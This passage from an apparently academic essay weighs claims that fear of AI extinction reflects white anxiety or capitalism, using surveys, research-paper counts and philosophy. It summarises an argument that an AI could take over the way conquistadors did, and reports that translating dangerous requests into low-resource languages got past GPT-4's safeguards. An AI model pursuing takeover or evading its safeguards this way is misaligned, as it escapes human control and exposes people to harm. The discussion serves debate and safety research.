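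Ali's argument also differs from those of critics who might seem to agree with him. In Atanasoski and Vora's account of machine servants, white people keep the rank of human, whereas in Ali's they move above it and leave it to everyone else. Katz says that AI serves and resembles white supremacy, but Ali proposes that AI *is* white supremacy in a new form.

The stronger claim, that AI itself is a form of whiteness, is harder to test. Suppose a clinic in Lagos uses a program to find tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Ali could object that an American company owns the program, or that badly paid workers labelled the images. These objections are about who controls the technology and who profits from it, which is Katz's claim, and they would hold even if AI itself were not a form of whiteness.

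The later paper takes danger from AI more seriously than the earlier one. It ends with the Butlerian Jihad, a war in the backstory of Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels in which humans destroy all thinking machines. Ali expects the world's oppressed to fight back if "the machine" starts a crusade of its own. Anyone would consider a system that controls whole populations and exterminates some of them a catastrophe. Ali worries about the people who would control such a system, whereas risk theorists mostly worry that it would be beyond anyone's control.

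### Chiang and the strawberry machine

In 2017 Elon Musk told American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation. He had also given an interviewer the example of a strawberry-picking AI that keeps improving until it covers the world with strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) argued that this machine behaves like a technology company, growing as fast as it can, destroying its competitors and ignoring the damage. It also lacks insight, by which Chiang means the ability to step back and ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. In his view, billionaires have made "a devil in their own image", expecting a superintelligence to stop at nothing because they stop at nothing themselves.

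The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), on his blog Slate Star Codex. Chiang's explanation relies on what psychologists call projection, attributing one's own faults to others. Alexander warned that amateur therapists use this idea to dismiss real complaints. For example, a woman says she thinks her husband hates their children, a listener decides she must hate them herself, and then it turns out the husband has been abusing them.

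He added that anyone who looks for resemblances will find them, and offered a parody in which star physicists such as Einstein imagine collapsed stars that suck in everything nearby because they themselves draw money away from the humanities. The story fits, but it has no bearing on whether black holes exist.

Alexander also disputed the history. He said the argument came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, who initially had no connection with the technology industry's billionaires, and that philosophers and scientists such as Chalmers and Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the billionaires did. This is a good objection to the claim that Silicon Valley invented the danger in its own image, but a weaker one to the claim that Musk found the danger easy to believe in because he knew how companies behave.

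Some of Alexander's readers protested that Chiang was writing about capitalism and only using AI to illustrate it. On that reading, his comparison supports the goal premise. Alexander gave the example of Facebook, where everyone knows that friendships away from the screen matter, but the company had no incentive to act on that knowledge. If an organisation made of humans can pursue a goal that few of them would defend, a machine presumably could too. If technology companies are as reckless as Chiang thinks, that is also a reason to worry about what they build.

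Chiang has since criticised the risk argument directly. According to University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he has argued that an intelligence explosion looks less plausible the more one examines its assumptions. This objection addresses a step in the argument and doesn't depend on his opinion of billionaires. He still holds that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it. Ali would reply that "capitalism" leaves out race, a complaint he made in 2019 about other critics who called the AI apocalypse a distraction, though he sympathised with them.

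### Conquistadors as evidence

Some risk theorists openly compare superintelligence to European conquerors. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses three of them to defend the means premise against the view that an AI could take over only if it first became more powerful than the rest of the world combined.

Kokotajlo concludes from three conquests that a small force with somewhat better technology and diplomacy can occasionally defeat a far larger one, even if it arrives knowing little and its members quarrel throughout. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he captured the capital of an empire of several million. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese, seized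 ports around the Indian Ocean from states that sometimes had more cannons than he did. On this view, an AI might need neither miraculous weapons nor unlimited powers of persuasion to take over. Kokotajlo warns at the outset that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

Kokotajlo's own figures complicate the idea that a small force defeated the Aztecs. In the final assault on their capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous allies, so Spaniards made up at most about 1% of his army. The allies had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs, and the Spanish betrayed them afterwards. Kokotajlo sensibly concludes that an AI takeover might look less like robots fighting humans than like humans with AI advisers fighting humans without them, with the advisers in charge by the end.

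Readers also told Kokotajlo that he had underestimated smallpox. He conceded that his lesson might apply only in times of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. Albuquerque had no epidemic to help him, which supports Kokotajlo. But Kokotajlo is wrong to suggest that such expeditions rarely failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them survived. Albuquerque failed to take Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513, the year by which he had supposedly completed his plan. The cases suggest that such conquests are occasionally possible, which is all Kokotajlo claims, but not that they are likely.

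Critics could take the comparison as a sign of bad conscience, with the heirs of colonisers expecting something stronger to treat them as their ancestors treated others. In *The War of the Worlds* (1898), one clear example from Western fiction, H. G. Wells asks readers not to judge the invading Martians too harshly and reminds them of what European settlers did to the people of Tasmania.

But a comparison can express guilt and still be good evidence. One test is whether it would persuade someone with nothing to feel guilty about, and the comparison to the conquistadors should. The descendants of the Aztecs and the Incas have better reason than anyone to believe that newcomers with modest advantages can take everything. However, the comparison supports only the means premise. Cortés already wanted gold and power when he landed, and his example doesn't show whether a machine would want either.

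Another risk is repeating the colonisers' belief that their victories proved their minds superior. Kokotajlo credits much of their success to cunning, but he says this cunning came from practice. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century building forts along the African coast. He rejects the idea that one small region happened to produce so many exceptionally talented men.

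### Who ought to be afraid

"Losing dominance" can mean losing power over others or losing control of one's own life. Estrada (2020), in *Human supremacy as posthuman risk*, brings these meanings closer together by comparing the principle that human interests always come first to white supremacy. He is right that officials who promise "human-centred" AI seldom say which humans they mean. But people can fear being ruled by machines without having ruled anyone or wanting to.

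If the fear is mainly about power over others, as Ali's account suggests, white people should worry more than other people, men more than women, and people in the West more than people elsewhere. Worry should also be high among voters who already feel that white people are losing ground. Chiang's account implies that people in the technology industry should be unusually frightened.

Research on risk gives a reason to expect white men to fear superintelligence less than other people do. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported a survey of about 1,500 Americans who rated 25 hazards, from nuclear waste to sunbathing. White men rated the hazards as less risky than white women and non-white people of either sex did. About 30% of the white men accounted for most of the difference. This group was better educated, richer and more conservative than the other respondents, and trusted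 authorities more. The researchers suggested that white men see less danger in technology because they do more than others to create it, run it and profit from it. Dan Kahan and colleagues later argued that people play down a danger when admitting it would threaten an activity their status depends on.

This "white male effect" and White Crisis both start from the idea that people protect their position, but they differ on whether AI supports or threatens that position. A man who thinks of AI as his industry should see little danger in it, while one who expects it to replace him should see a lot.

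Each theory makes different predictions about the people who first stated the risk and the people who believe in it now. Ali's claim is mainly about the first group. Polls in 2026 can test whether the fear depends on a threatened racial position to persist, but they cannot explain why Bostrom wrote a paper in 2002.

### Who is afraid

In spring 2026, 45% of the 1,099 American citizens YouGov (2026) surveyed were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. White men are roughly 30% of American adults, so even if all of them were concerned, a third of the concerned people would not be white men, and the true share is surely much higher. The overall figure was almost the same, 46%, when YouGov asked more than 20,000 adults in April 2023. Concern fell between the two polls, since YouGov (2025) reported a rise after March 2025.

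The 2026 survey also broke down answers to more general questions by sex and race:

| Group | People in sample | AI will be bad for society | AI will be bad for own life | Scared by AI's advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 533 | 40% | 24% | 19% |
| Women | 566 | 50% | 33% | 27% |
| White | 723 | 48% | 31% | 24% |
| Black | 141 | 30% | 15% | 20% |
| Hispanic | 156 | 39% | 22% | 20% |

The difference between white and Black respondents is the best survey evidence for Ali. Only 141 Black people took part, but the 18-point gap on the question about society is too large to put down to chance, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Age does not explain the gap, since the youngest and oldest adults were equally pessimistic. The gap also fits Cave's suggestion that people whom Western ideas of intelligence rank lowest have less to fear from a superior machine. Still, Black respondents were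 hardly more hopeful than white ones. The main difference was that they were twice as likely to expect AI's effects to be neither good nor bad. The gap between white and Hispanic respondents is within the margin of error.

The difference between the sexes goes against the thesis. Women have no more power to lose than men, yet they were more pessimistic on all three questions. A Fox News poll of voters found the same pattern, with women more likely than men to want slower development. The white male effect predicts this difference between the sexes, but not the racial result. YouGov's tables do not combine sex with race, so they could hide a small group of very relaxed white men among white people who are otherwise worried.

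All three questions in the table also cover far more than extinction. Someone who thinks AI will be bad for society may be thinking about fake videos. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main fear is a line of self-driving trucks on the interstate. He could lose his job, and that is a reason to worry regardless of his race.

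Polling by party is harder to reconcile with Ali's argument. Ali sees Trump's rise as a response to White Crisis. If fear of AI came from the same anxiety, Republicans should fear AI more than Democrats do. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race.

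Ali describes conservative backlash and transhumanism as parallel responses to one crisis. On this account, a white voter who blames immigration need not also blame machines. But if that is right, the thesis applies only to a small educated elite and doesn't explain most Americans' worries.

The same YouGov poll counts against Chiang. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned about technology ending humanity, compared with 41% of all Americans. But that group includes everyone from founders to support staff, so Chiang could still be right about the billionaires.

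The fear also seems weak in most of the people who report it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, of whom 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Anxiety about losing racial dominance has decided elections, and voters who felt similar anxiety about AI would presumably rank it higher.

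Comparisons between countries give Ali's argument more support. In 2025 the Pew Research Center published a survey of 25 countries that asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI. About half were more concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with 16% in South Korea. Most of the countries with the highest concern have white majorities, though Brazil does not. But the question did not mention extinction, and differences in people's confidence that their government will manage AI well, or that technology will make them richer, could also explain the ranking.

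### Researchers and the people who work on safety

Among AI experts, as among the public, men are more optimistic about AI than women. Pew surveyed about 1,000 American AI experts in 2024 and found that 63% of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 36% of the women. Men dominate the field, so its public optimism comes disproportionately from them. If fear of AI expressed the anxiety of professional men, the women should have been more optimistic than the men.

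In a 2016 survey led by Katja Grace, researchers from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task in about 30 years, on average, and those from North America in about 74. The question was about what machines will be able to do, not whether to fear them, but the answers count against the view that only Westerners take such machines seriously.

Ali's claim about the make-up of the risk community is better supported. In 2019 he based it partly on a magazine photograph of six experts on existential threats, captioned as the Earth's guardians. All six were white Europeans, and four were men. Six people are a poor sample, but larger counts give a similar result. Effective altruism has funded much of the work on AI risk, and in a 2022 survey of the movement, about three-quarters of respondents were white and about two-thirds were men.

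The community that warns about AI risk should be compared with AI research as a whole. The think tank MacroPolo looked at researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 47% of the top researchers had taken their first degree in China, and 18% in the United States. The people who build AI are therefore much less white than the people best known for warning about it. Something has made the warning more attractive, or the community easier to join, for white Westerners. That could be White Crisis, or it could be that the community grew out of English-language blogs and student groups at a few rich universities and recruited its members' friends. The second explanation would produce the same disparity without any hidden fear.

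"White" also fits some of the founders awkwardly. Wiener, Good and Yudkowsky all came from Jewish families, and many white supremacists did not accept Jews as white. Ali lists Jews among the outsiders against whom Christian Europe defined itself. He could reply, correctly, that all three had the standing of white people in the countries where they worked, but they are still odd representatives of a Christian anxiety that goes back to the Crusades.

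### Warnings from China

Warnings about superintelligence have also appeared in China's official press, which would be surprising if the fear belonged to a threatened white elite. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay warning that the most advanced models were beginning to slip out of human control and that an intelligence explosion could endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, knew of no stronger language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Several Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, had already met Western colleagues in Beijing in March 2024 and signed a joint statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval.

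Ali could reply that the Chinese authors borrowed a Western idea, and "intelligence explosion" is indeed Good's phrase. But people borrow ideas for their own reasons, and the party's theorists had no obvious motive to adopt a white anxiety.

A better reply is that China's leaders have their own dominance to protect. A party that insists on controlling the press, the army and the internet has good reason to dislike a machine that nobody controls. Ali's later paper provides a basis for this reply by listing China with the United States among the states that place themselves above the law. The reply may well be correct, but it explains the fear by power rather than whiteness. It also conflicts with the original thesis, which describes White Crisis as the fear that non-white peoples are rising. For more than a century, China has been one of the peoples that writers on white decline feared most,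 yet here its leaders share the fear that the thesis attributes to white people.

Ali could also fall back on his own qualification that White Crisis only contributes to the fear, since a contributing cause in Oxford or California need not be at work in Beijing. That position is consistent, and it leaves him with a claim about how the fear took shape in the West and why certain people there found it compelling. To support that claim, he would need evidence from those people's letters, mailing lists and memoirs. The most damaging document from those archives so far, Bostrom's 1996 email, is about the IQ of Black people and does not mention machines.

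## Whose deaths and whose world count as the end of humanity

People who worry about AI may have a narrow idea of whom they want to save, even if fear of losing dominance does not explain their worry. Several critics say that writers on existential risk use "humanity" to mean everyone but picture the way of life of well-off Westerners, much as Wynter says the West mistakes Man for the human. A related charge is that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people AI already harms.

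### Worlds that have already ended

In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury (2020) ask whose world people expect to end. They examine popular writing on human extinction, global catastrophes and ecological collapse, and conclude that its authors are less concerned with the future in general than with "securing white futures". They prefer the futures imagined by Black, Indigenous and other writers of colour.

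Some peoples have already lived through something like the end of the world. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 56 million Indigenous people in the Americas had died by 1600 because of the European conquest, roughly 90% of the population there and a tenth of the world's population. In *The End of the World, for Whom?*, a climate activist describes growing up out of "shattered post-apocalyptic worlds" and says that warnings of a coming apocalypse remind people from those worlds how forgotten they are.

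Mitchell and Chaudhury's reading of particular texts is less reliable. In a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, the economist Robin Hanson suggested stocking underground refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, because a hundred survivors could not run an industrial society. Mitchell and Chaudhury wrote that he "quite literally" proposed imprisoning and enslaving people of colour so that whiteness could regenerate. Hanson replied in *Bizarre Accusations* that he meant to hire the hunter-gatherers and farmers. His chapter said that they would need to be "disciplined enough to wait peacefully", and one of his readers suspected that Mitchell and Chaudhury took this to mean disciplined by someone else. The passage does not mention force, so the accusation of slavery is wrong.

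Hanson also asked how repopulating the world with people of colour could promote whiteness. Mitchell and Chaudhury can answer that "whiteness" in this literature means a social position rather than a skin colour. A fairer criticism is that Hanson treats the foragers' way of life as a stage on the way to someone else's, because he describes the survivors' descendants as retracing the path from hunting through farming to industry. However, he wrote only that they could "consider" returning to industry.

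### The apocalypse from below

Apocalyptic thinking also appears in Black history and literature. *The Apocalypse from Below* (Davidson, 2024) draws on Mitchell and Chaudhury but defends apocalyptic thinking by oppressed people. Visions of the last days inspired Nat Turner's slave revolt in Virginia in 1831. In "The Comet", a 1920 story by W. E. B. Du Bois, a disaster destroys New York, and a Black survivor can eat in a hotel that would have turned him away before. The novelist N. K. Jemisin has described Black history as "the apocalypse again and again and again".

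Davidson borrows from just war theory, which judges a war by its causes, conduct and consequences. Davidson argues that other defenders of apocalyptic thinking have concentrated on conduct and paid too little attention to causes. Oppressed people can gain little from ordinary reform if a society depends on keeping them down. Imagining the end of that society helps them understand their position and gives them something to hope for. Powerful people have other options, which apocalyptic talk hides. Davidson's examples of this "apocalypse from above" include billionaires who say the only way to survive dangers such as misaligned AI is to build bunkers or space colonies.

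The description also fits a company that says it has to build superintelligence because somebody else will. It fits Yudkowsky badly, because he treats continuing the research as a choice and demands that governments stop it. Extinction also differs from most of Davidson's cases because it leaves nobody to enjoy what comes next. Du Bois's hero benefits from the end of segregated New York only because he survives it.

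Some critical theorists are also wary of hopeful alternatives. Chipato and Chandler warn that Black and Indigenous visions of the future can repeat the modern faith in progress they were meant to escape.

### One people or everyone

Bostrom classed genocide as terminal but local, so the complete destruction of one people falls outside his definition of existential risk. Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object in The Good Robot's *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods* that this way of thinking assumes genocides matter less than mass extinctions.

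Suppose that a government might use autonomous weapons to kill every member of a people of one million, and that a machine nobody controls might kill all eight billion humans. There are at least three ways to compare the genocide with the extinction:

- Count the people alive now. The extinction is 8,000 times worse.
- Count future lives too. If humanity would otherwise have another eight trillion members, the extinction costs about eight trillion lives. The genocide also prevents the victims' descendants from being born, but someone who adds up total lives may expect other peoples to grow and make up the number. The genocide then still costs one million lives, and the extinction is about eight million times worse.
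- Count peoples. Humans speak roughly 7,000 languages, so if each stands for one people, the extinction destroys 7,000 peoples and the genocide destroys one.

The extinction is worse on every count because it kills the million as well. But which danger deserves money first also depends on how likely each one is. The table uses a 20% probability for the genocide and two probabilities for the extinction, including 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each figure is the loss multiplied by its probability.

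| What is counted | Genocide, 20% chance | Extinction, 1 in 100,000 | Extinction, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 200,000 | 80,000 | 400 million |
| Present and future lives | 200,000 | 80 million | 400 billion |
| Peoples | 0.2 | 0.07 | 350 |

If extinction is very unlikely, which catastrophe to prevent first depends on what is counted. Counting living people or peoples favors preventing the genocide, while counting future lives favors preventing extinction. If the probability of extinction is 5%, all three methods favor preventing extinction, unless the money would do far more to prevent the genocide. A critic who rejects the priority claim by changing what is counted therefore also has to argue that extinction is improbable or that money does little to prevent it. A critic could instead reject such calculations altogether, for instance because a government that threatens a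 minority owes it protection whatever the totals are.

The critics' case is strongest against the second method, because it treats peoples as replaceable, and few people would think of their own nation that way. If a people disappears and others fill its land, the total recovers and no longer reflects the loss.

A catastrophe with a few survivors is even more awkward for risk theorists. If everyone died except 10,000 people in well-stocked shelters, and their descendants rebuilt an industrial society, the disaster would not be existential, because humanity would have recovered. It would be a global catastrophe, a looser category that, according to *Extinction of the human species* (2025), generally covers events that could seriously damage human well-being. It would horrify any risk theorist, but those who rest their case on future generations have to regard it as much less bad than extinction,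 even though nearly all of the world's peoples would be gone. By this reasoning a few survivors count as humanity, whatever their race, but in practice the owners of shelters are likely to be rich.

### Race in 69,290 research papers

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, looked for a similar narrowing in published research. They collected the papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 for the main programmes of ten leading conferences (four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on ethics). After dropping those without a usable abstract, they had 69,290 papers.

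A language model used titles and abstracts to sort the papers into four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, and general machine learning. A second model recorded the methods, evidence and any mention of harm or race in the 8,374 ethics and safety papers. Silva and Oduro kept the 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers in which the ethical or safety concern was at least as important as any other goal.

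The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), overtaking the number of ethics papers. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned a harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset, and none named Black communities.

Silva and Oduro derived three predictions from Wynter's work and stated what result would contradict each one. They report that all three held.

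| Prediction | What would contradict it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research on racial harm stays out of the conferences where safety researchers publish | It rises at machine-learning and language conferences alongside safety | 55% of 254 race-focused papers appeared at the ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all papers |
| Safety researchers rely on measurements of models | They use evidence from people, deployed systems or audits nearly as often as ethics researchers do | Participants: 1.1% of safety papers, 9.8% of ethics papers. Deployed systems: 0.8% and 4.8%. Audits: 0.4% and 4.9% |
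| Researchers describe racial harm as bias, not as a safety problem | They describe it in safety terms | 3 of the 254 papers did so |

They do not mention registering these predictions publicly before they collected the data, so readers have to take the order of events on trust.

### How much the definitions decide

Each paper could belong to only one class. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, and safety as research on making highly capable systems understandable, obedient and secure against misuse and catastrophe. They also told the models to put social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem for advanced systems. The count of safety papers that discuss race would therefore usually have excluded a paper about racist chatbots.

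The definitions also explain much of the gap between 11% and 78%. Papers counted as ethics because they were about harm to people, so most of them would be expected to mention such harm. A mention of catastrophic risk alone did not count as a mention of harm to people, so a paper on stopping AI from helping someone start a pandemic could have been recorded as mentioning none.

Silva and Oduro admit that "race research is classified as ethics" is partly true by construction. They therefore offer three measures that they say do not depend on the class labels: how often safety papers discuss race, which vocabulary authors use for racial harm, and where race-focused papers appear. The first does depend on the labels, because they determine which papers count as safety papers. The vocabulary measure is better because it covers all 254 race-focused papers regardless of class, but it may show only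 that people who study discrimination use that word for it.

The evidence about conferences is the most independent, but it is mixed. Machine-learning conferences published 76% of all papers but only 12% of the race-focused ones. Language conferences published 21% of all papers and 33% of the race-focused ones, so they hardly exclude research on race.

The near-absence of race from AI safety research depends heavily on how safety is defined. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes the simple view that AI safety is any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, though it also gives evidence that people in the field often speak and act otherwise. Under the simple view, every study of racist software is safety research, so race is no longer nearly absent. Silva and Oduro also compared their labels with those of an earlier study that used a broader definition. They put only 27% of the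 1,882 papers that study called safety in their own safety class.

Their checks give good reason to trust the coding itself. They had a model from another company recode a sample, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two coders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.91 for whether a paper names Black communities and 0.70 for whether it mentions social harm. It was only 0.46 for whether safety or ethics was central enough to keep the paper. But kappa falls when most papers get the same answer, and the models agreed on 85% of papers. One of the two researchers then judged 131 disagreements and sided with the original label in 96. These checks would miss a mistake that both models made, or a discussion of race that appears only in the body of a paper.

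A division of labour would also produce all three results, just as heart specialists seldom write about broken legs. Counting mentions of other groups would be one way to tell the two explanations apart. If safety papers also never mention women, children or disabled people, the field neglects people in general rather than Black people in particular. Silva and Oduro coded only race. They also conclude that whether a harm is treated as catastrophe or bias depends on who is harmed and not on how severe the harm is, but they did not measure severity.

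Their safety class is also not a good sample of research on extinction. Nearly three-quarters of it is research on how models work internally, attempts to make them misbehave, and training to make them behave. Twenty-eight papers cover the topics closest to the extinction argument, such as AI systems that scheme against their makers or help build biological weapons.

The safety policies of the leading AI companies require action when a model could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or could escape control. Most don't require action over racial discrimination, although NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes. Silva and Oduro also found studies showing that safety measures themselves, including filters for toxic language, can harm speakers of African American English. These studies appeared as ethics research, so the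 people who build the filters may not read them.

### Two communities that rarely write together

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, traces the AI safety community's epistemic culture, or shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge, to effective altruism and the idea of existential risk. It describes four ways members spread their ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Princeton CITP, which hosted a talk on the work, adds that members now have jobs across industry, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a lasting say in debates about AI. A community like this can grow quickly without many outsiders checking its assumptions. But forums and prizes also invite criticism, and their existence does not make the ideas wrong.

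*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), the earlier study with the broader definition, examined co-authorship in 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category, more than would be expected if the labels were random. Five or fewer co-authorships linked 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% expected by chance.

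The division is real but less complete than the headline figure suggests. Just over half of these authors belonged to neither camp, because their papers contained keywords from both. Roytburg and Miller also stress that 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps. When they shuffled the labels at random, the share was still 53%, so most of that concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors. People in different specialties also usually don't write papers together, so a comparison with, say, researchers in vision and language would show whether safety and ethics are unusually distant.

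### Whether extinction talk distracts

Critics often say that the separation has a cost for people whom AI harms now. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and urged people to discuss actual risks instead. Bareis and colleagues similarly argue that speculation about AI going rogue gets in the way of regulating present harms. Put in order, the argument runs:

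1. Talk of extinction attracts attention, money and political effort.
2. Much of this would otherwise have gone to reducing present harms.
3. So talk of extinction leaves present harms worse than they would have been.

The second step is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, so it needs evidence. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it for public concern in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could cause, how likely this was and how much it would matter.

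The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

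This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about discrimination. But participants could rate every risk highly without having to choose between them, whereas parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, according to the University of Zurich.

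Warnings of extinction may not be very effective at getting the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, argue that these warnings have not produced lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine the institutional version of the distraction charge. They list four supposed effects of extinction talk: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by technology executives, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for the future. For each, they ask whether it is happening, whether extinction talk caused it and whether it draws effort away from present harms. For example, investment in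 generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains this better than warnings of doom do. They conclude that the charge is largely unsupported, though they grant that some distraction is possible.

They ask the right causal questions, but their evidence is thin and consists mostly of news reports. One of them also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. They point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. In September 2025, after their paper appeared, he signed a different bill, which requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. This removes one of the paper's main examples, though it doesn't show that lawmakers neglected other issues.

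The critics' evidence is similarly weak on whether concern about existential risk draws resources away from present harms. In 2023 Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson wrote in *AI safety on whose terms?* that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Those cuts are consistent with the critics' charge, but technology companies were laying off many kinds of staff at the time, and nobody has shown that the money moved from one team to the other.

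Silva and Oduro's figures allow a rough test of whether safety research has pushed ethics research aside, though they did not set out to test this. As safety papers multiplied, ethics papers also rose, from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, or from 4.6% of all papers to 6.0%. Race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 to 69, or from about 0.24% to 0.34%. This growth is evidence against displacement, but at the machine-learning and language conferences alone, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2%. Ethics might also have grown faster without competition from safety. A better test would track spending on present harms by funders that took up extinction research and compare it with spending by similar funders that did not.

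### Room for race in safety work

Some advocates of the extinction argument have invited the charge. Silva and Oduro quote the physicist Max Tegmark, who was asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance and answered that once everyone is extinct, all other issues "cease to even matter". That is true after an extinction, but those issues still matter before one, just as people still want medical treatment even though they will eventually die.

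The priority claim is that extinction risk comes before many present harms. It is compatible with work on those harms, and it does not excuse safety researchers from addressing the harm their own methods do. A team that builds a filter for abusive language can test it on African American English, just as a drug company tests a medicine on both sexes. This takes little extra work and doesn't change the order of priorities. A company can also follow NVIDIA and add large-scale discrimination to the harms that trigger a review, while keeping all its checks for biological weapons.

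The conflict arises when one budget can fund either a study of discrimination or a study of loss of control over AI. Someone who accepts that preventing extinction takes priority will usually choose the second. Silva and Oduro would not, because they regard anti-Blackness as a catastrophe in its own right, one that has already killed people on an enormous scale. They can hold this view and still accept that extinction would be worse, as long as they count more than extinction as a catastrophe. But they also need a reason to think that money spent on reducing racism would do as much good as money spent on preventing extinction, and their count of research papers can't provide one.

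Even people who care only about the largest disasters have reason to ask whom safety measures leave out. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated dangerous requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Guarani. They got past GPT-4's safeguards for 79% of the requests by trying several of these languages, compared with less than 1% in English. The safeguards protected English speakers best, and anyone planning an attack could get around them with a translation program.

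## What the social origin of a belief shows about its truth

Many of the critics try to explain why people believe AI could end humanity. Ali attributes the belief to white people's fear of losing dominance, an explanation for which the survey evidence is mixed. O'Sullivan attributes it to money from effective altruism. The belief could be true even if both explanations are right, but readers who rely on specialists need to know how much such explanations should change their minds.

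### The genetic fallacy

The Greek poet Xenophanes said that if horses could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses. He implied that the Greeks believed in humanlike gods only because they were human. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, points out that this feels like a strong objection to Greek religion, even though the gods might still happen to look human. Someone who infers from a belief's origin that it is false commits the genetic fallacy, a term Srinivasan traces to a 1934 book by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel.

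In a book he wrote in exile in Istanbul, the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach separated the "context of discovery", how someone arrives at a theory, from the "context of justification", what supports it. He had a personal reason to insist on this separation, because the Nazis had condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his, and he had lost his post in Berlin in 1933. His case shows the danger of rejecting a theory because of the race of the people who proposed it.

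Still, a belief's origin sometimes matters. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) gives the example of someone who believes a cat is on the mat after seeing it from a few feet away in daylight. Looking is a reliable method, so the belief is probably true. A belief that comes from a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, has no such support. But the toy is right about half the time, so the belief isn't probably false either. A belief's origin makes it probably false only if the source is wrong more often than right, and Klement thinks such sources are rare. Racial anxiety or a rich donor could make someone's belief in AI risk unreliable, but it would be much harder to show that either made the belief probably false.

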